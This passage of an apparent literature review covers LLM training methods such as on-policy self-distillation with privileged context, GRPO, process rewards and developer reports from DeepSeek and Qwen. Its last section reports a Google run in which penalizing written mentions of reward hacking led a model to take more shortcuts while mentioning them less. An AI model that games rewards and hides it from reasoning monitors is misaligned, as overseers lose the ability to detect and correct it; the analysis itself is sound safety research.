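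Adding rewards for completed tasks improved on both methods. With 99% of the weight on GRPO's credit and 1% on self-distillation from full records, the 4B instruction model reached 95.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 85.0% for GRPO alone. The same mixture beat GRPO by 6.8 points on τ²-retail and by one point on AppWorld. During training on ALFWorld, the context helped most in the first pass through the tasks. After that, GRPO kept improving while the runs with privileged context stalled or declined.

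### When the reference solves another problem

Privileged context gives a model more information and also changes how it predicts text. A worked reference solution may prompt the teacher to reason more carefully, and a teacher in thinking mode differs from a student with thinking off even when the teacher has no reference. Four studies in 2026 tested how much of the gain in mathematics depends on the reference.

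*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) replaced each reference with a worked solution to a different problem and told the teacher that this solution was not a hint. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) made a similar comparison and also removed the reference altogether. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) removed the reference at three model sizes. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared no reference with six references written for each problem, all with the same answer but different amounts of reasoning.

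The table shows gains over the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over each study's mathematics tests. A dash marks a comparison that the row does not cover.

| Study and model | Thinking in tests | Correct reference | Solution to another problem | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, 1.7B | On | 3.6 | 4.3 | – |
| Ichihara and colleagues, 4B | Off | 4.4 | 7.4 | −17.8 |
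| Ichihara and colleagues, 8B | Off | 10.7 | 21.0 | – |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, teacher's thinking off | Off | 23.9 | 32.0 | – |
| Shrestha and Tessier, 8B, teacher's thinking on | Off | 23.8 | – | 24.7 |
| Li and colleagues, average of 1.7B, 4B and 8B | On | 2.7 | – | 1.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.7B, polished solution | On | 3.1 | – | 1.8 |

When the teacher used thinking mode, most or all of the gain remained without a reference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the polished solution added 1.3 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six kinds of reference. The full reasoning, almost ten times as long, added only about 0.6 points. Even the answer to a different problem led to a gain of 1.7 points. The reference made a clearer difference in another model, SmolLM3-3B, where the full reasoning added two points after 50 updates.

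The students probably acquired a way of reasoning that the model already had. With thinking off, Shrestha and Tessier's 8B student solved 25.0% of the AIME 2024 competition problems before training, 66.7% after training with correct references, and 71.9% after training with solutions to other problems. The untrained model scored 75.8% on the same competition in thinking mode, according to Zhao and colleagues, so the training brought the student closer to what it could already do in that mode. Shrestha and Tessier also found that changes in the student's predictions resembled the model's thinking mode more than they resembled the effect of the reference, although contexts from other problems produced much of the same resemblance.

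When thinking was off for both teacher and student, some worked solution did seem necessary. In Ichihara and colleagues' 4B experiment, training without any reference reduced accuracy to about 1%, and giving the teacher only the final answer also made the student worse. The collapse without a reference is hard to interpret, because the teacher and student then start with almost the same predictions, which should leave little to learn. It suggests that the training was unstable. Giving the teacher worked physics problems also made the student worse, so the context has to be of a suitable kind, even if it doesn't have to solve the problem the student is given.

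The imitation gap may explain why giving the teacher a solution to another problem can work better than giving it the correct one. The correct solution lets the teacher skip reasoning that the student still has to do. A solution to another problem reveals almost nothing about the current one, so the teacher's predictions contain less that the student can't reproduce.

Outside mathematics, a reference that matches the task can be essential. Zou and colleagues trained the 4B instruction model on ALFWorld, where it initially scored 10.4%. It reached 87.9% when the teacher saw a record of the same task, 34.8% when the record came from a different ALFWorld task, and 5.4% when it came from a different environment. About a third of the gain thus came from seeing any successful attempt at the game, and the rest depended on matching the attempt to the task. A matching record probably helps because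 it shows which action should replace the student's mistake in the current room. The corrected habits, such as cleaning an object before putting it away, then carry over to new tasks.

### Teaching a model that already reasons at length

Self-distillation can help or harm depending on whether the student writes its attempts with thinking on or off. Li and colleagues had a teacher in thinking mode reread the student's attempts. Accuracy in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the student wrote those attempts with thinking off, but fell to 50.7% when it wrote them with thinking on. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal in two model families while keeping the problems, references and tests fixed.

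Length may be part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues trained on only the first 1,024 tokens of each attempt, which covers all of a direct answer but only the opening of a long chain of reasoning. A teacher that knows the solution may also discourage useful checking. They found that every kind of reference lowered the average probability of words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a correction. However, the probability also fell for direct answers, where training helped, and reducing the pressure on those words barely changed how often the student used them. Suppressed checking is therefore a plausible explanation, but their experiment did not confirm it.

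### Do the trends with size conflict?

The results of Hübotter and colleagues and those of Hossain and colleagues point in opposite directions, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Baseline | Privileged context | Task | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | GRPO | Test output and the model's own correct attempts | Programming | Off |
| Hossain and colleagues | Untrained model | Written solutions | Competition mathematics | Off for attempts, on for the teacher and tests |
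| Zou and colleagues | Untrained model | A stronger model's attempts, or hints | Tasks with many actions | Two instruction models and one thinking model |

The choice of baseline doesn't explain the disagreement. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of self-distillation still falls with model size when the baseline is GRPO instead of the untrained model. Its advantage over GRPO is 2.5 points at 1.7B, 1.4 at 4B and −0.1 at 8B.

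Thinking mode is a better candidate. With thinking off, Ichihara and colleagues' gains from correct references rose from 4.4 points at 4B to 10.7 at 8B, so larger models don't always benefit less from reference solutions in mathematics. Their 8B model had far more room to improve, because it started at about 20% on the three competitions, whereas Hossain and colleagues' 8B model started at 63% in thinking mode. But the gains from solutions to other problems grew even faster with size, from 7.4 to 21.0 points, so the larger gains from correct references are not evidence that larger models learned more from the correct solution.

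The kind of context probably matters too. To use an error message, a model has to work out which part of the program caused it, which is harder for a weak model. A written solution already contains the reasoning, so it can help a weak model that couldn't have found that reasoning, but it adds less once the model can solve the problem alone. Error messages would then become more useful as competence grows, and reference solutions less useful. No experiment here isolates this effect, because Hübotter and colleagues changed model size and competence together and used different tasks from the studies of reference solutions. A direct test would give the same models both kinds of context on the same programming questions, with error messages from unrelated programs as a control.

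## What developers of large models report

When developers of large models have a stronger model available, they often train weaker ones on its text or token probabilities. When they don't, the best-documented projects rely mostly on checks of the final answer. Developers' reports are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because developers rarely change one thing at a time. Companies may also leave failed methods unpublished and keep very successful ones secret.

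### Checking answers instead of steps

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The first version, R1-Zero, learned through GRPO, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for marking off its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

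The team tried process reward models early in the project but gave them up for three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because models may label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. And once a model supplies the scores, the policy learns to exploit them, so the reward model needs retraining, which takes compute and complicates training.

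R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts (10,400 updates with 512 attempts each), roughly 70 times the 75,000 solutions covered by Lightman and colleagues' large human labeling effort. Long reasoning also makes steps harder to judge. R1-Zero often reconsiders what it has written, so a wrong step may do no harm if a correction follows. Labels that count everything after the first mistake as wrong would penalize the correction too. Gan and colleagues trained a better policy with a reward model that allowed for such corrections than with a version that did not.

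DeepSeek's objection applies to learned scores more than to dense ones. For reasoning tasks, the team also avoided learned reward models that judge only the outcome. It used a reward model for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer training led to exploitation of the reward model. These reasons have little bearing on step rewards computed from reference solutions, which helped Palandye and colleagues' small model.

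Guo and colleagues don't give measurements for their failed attempts, and they warn that the failures don't prove the approach can't work. They found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but judged the benefit in reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. Singh and colleagues found much the same when they compared methods at equal compute.

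### Problems that the model never solves

In theory, feedback on steps is most valuable when a policy almost never completes a solution. Developers often handle this case by choosing easier problems or by providing demonstrations first. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems chosen to be as hard as possible but still learnable for the model at that stage. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a later model that also processes images, describes sampling 16 answers to each question with an image or video and discarding the question if all 16 were wrong.

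Developers may drop the hardest problems because that is the easiest option. A developer with plenty of problems loses little by doing so, whereas scoring the steps in attempted solutions requires a judge that is reliable on hard problems, and Agrawal and colleagues' reward model was not reliable on them.

Demonstrations make a first success more likely. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model and first trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. This model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and two further stages brought it to 79.8%, only slightly above R1-Zero's 77.9%. The examples therefore improved readability more than the final mathematics score.

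Practice and experiment seem to conflict on how many demonstrations to use. The Qwen3 developers preferred as few examples and training steps as possible at this stage, to avoid limiting what the model could learn later through reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues' small models did best after reinforcement learning if they had first trained on many long rationales. Model size could explain the difference, because Qwen used this procedure for its largest models, which may need fewer examples.

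### Learning from a stronger model

DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation for a 32-billion-parameter model, using tests that included GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One version went through more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates. The other learned to imitate 800,000 texts generated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning.

| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
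|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of R1's texts | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Imitation provided far more information than reinforcement learning. If the reinforcement learning run used as many attempts per update as R1-Zero's, it had roughly 5 million right-or-wrong rewards, carrying at most one bit each. If R1's texts averaged only 1,000 tokens, they would supply 800 million bits at Thinking Machines' estimate of one bit per token. Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning when Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters, but a 32B model has ample capacity for the extra information.

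The comparison leaves out the computation used to train R1. The distilled model learned from solutions that a model about 20 times its size had already found, while the other model had to find its own. The result is useful to a developer who already has a strong model, but it doesn't show that distillation takes less computation overall. Guo and colleagues think that progress beyond existing models may still need larger base models and more reinforcement learning.

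Guo and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning failed on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. As their answers got longer, these models tended to repeat themselves, and their accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the method's success depends on the model's capacity.

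Another run by the same developers suggests that a model's existing competence matters more than its size. They applied about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already specialized in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

Small models did well with distillation. The smallest model distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 83.9% of MATH problems. The large number of training examples may explain why it did so well despite the learnability gap that Li, Yue and colleagues found at this size. Short rationales might have worked even better.

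Qwen3's developers made distillation their standard method for small models. Only the largest models went through the full four-stage process, which includes two stages of reinforcement learning. The six smaller models, five with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion (3 billion active), learned from the larger ones in two phases. They were first trained to imitate text the teachers had generated. In the second phase, called *on-policy distillation*, each student generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for every token toward the teacher's.

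An 8B model scored 67.6% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work by one processor). The same starting model scored 74.4% after on-policy distillation, which took 1,800 GPU hours. Distillation also raised the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. This suggests that the teacher helped the student solve new problems, while reinforcement learning only made it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a small rise in that share could come from one problem.

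On-policy distillation partly avoids the difficulty small students have with long rationales, because the teacher gives feedback on text the student wrote. The teacher also has no reference solution hidden from the student, so there is no imitation gap. The student may still be too small to match the teacher's predictions.

Qwen's 8B model did learn from reinforcement learning, so the company's policy doesn't show that models below 32 billion parameters can't learn this way. The report gives savings in computation and development work as a reason for distillation. Qwen needed the large models anyway and could use them to teach six students. Busbridge and colleagues' results suggest that training a teacher for only one student would be a poor use of computation.

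Developers also use distillation to train large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. For each field, such as mathematics or coding, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist with demonstrations and GRPO. A single model then learned from all the specialists through on-policy distillation. Here the dense signal combines skills that separate training runs produced, so its use doesn't depend on the student being weak.

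Developers also give privileged information to the grader. In one stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning, a 72B model graded some of the policy's answers by comparing them with a reference answer that the policy could not see. The reference affected only the reward, so the policy never had to imitate predictions based on it. The developers used this method where fixed rules would have rejected correct answers worded differently.

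### Multi-token prediction in production

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a 671-billion-parameter model to predict two tokens at each position instead of one. DeepSeek-V4 keeps the method unchanged, on the grounds that V3 had already validated it. According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), other model families, including GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next, have adopted DeepSeek's design.

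*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the part of DeepSeek's model that predicts the second token also receives the first, unlike the heads that Gloeckle and colleagues tested. Knowing the first token makes the second, which is the extra target, easier to predict. Experiments with small models found that easier extra targets do less harm.

Speed is reason enough to adopt the method, even if it does not improve accuracy. When V3 generates text, it can draft the second token and then check it. About 85% to 90% of these drafts pass, so each round produces about 1.85 to 1.9 tokens on average. The report gives an actual speedup of 1.8 times, close to that limit. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) notes that fast generation is especially important for reasoning models because they write long answers.

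DeepSeek also tested whether the extra target improves the model, but according to the review, this test did not account for the added training time. A small gain after the same number of training tokens could disappear at equal compute, as it did for some step rewards. The use of multi-token prediction in very large models is only weak support for Gloeckle and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more, since developers would have reason to use the method for its speed alone.

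### A penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, Google disclosed a training run in which a penalty for earning reward in ways the developers did not intend had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

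Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

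If 26% more signs means 26% more shortcuts, there would be 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80, so most of the drop in wording would come from briefer or less explicit mentions. Anyone who counted only the words would wrongly conclude that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

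Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. The wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the first one. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, since a policy may find more of them as training continues, with or without the penalty.

Supervising a capable model's intermediate steps can teach it to hide shortcuts instead of giving them up. If training penalizes shortcuts that appear in the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking them or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts still earn reward, so hiding them can earn more than giving them up. A model can do this only if it can take the shortcut without writing it out. A weaker model that needs to write down its plan might lose the shortcut when it stops writing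 about it.

The run did not test that idea, because it did not compare models of different sizes. The ability to control written reasoning also does not depend only on general competence. Cheng notes that even weaker Gemini models have more of it than OpenAI's models, so another developer's model might respond differently to the same penalty.

Developers also differ in how far they supervise reasoning. DeepSeek judged the helpfulness of R1's answers only by their final summaries, to interfere less with the reasoning. But its safety reward covered the reasoning too, and another reward encouraged the model to reason in a single language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Google's result suggests that the safety reward might also teach a model to leave harmful reasoning unwritten instead of avoiding it.
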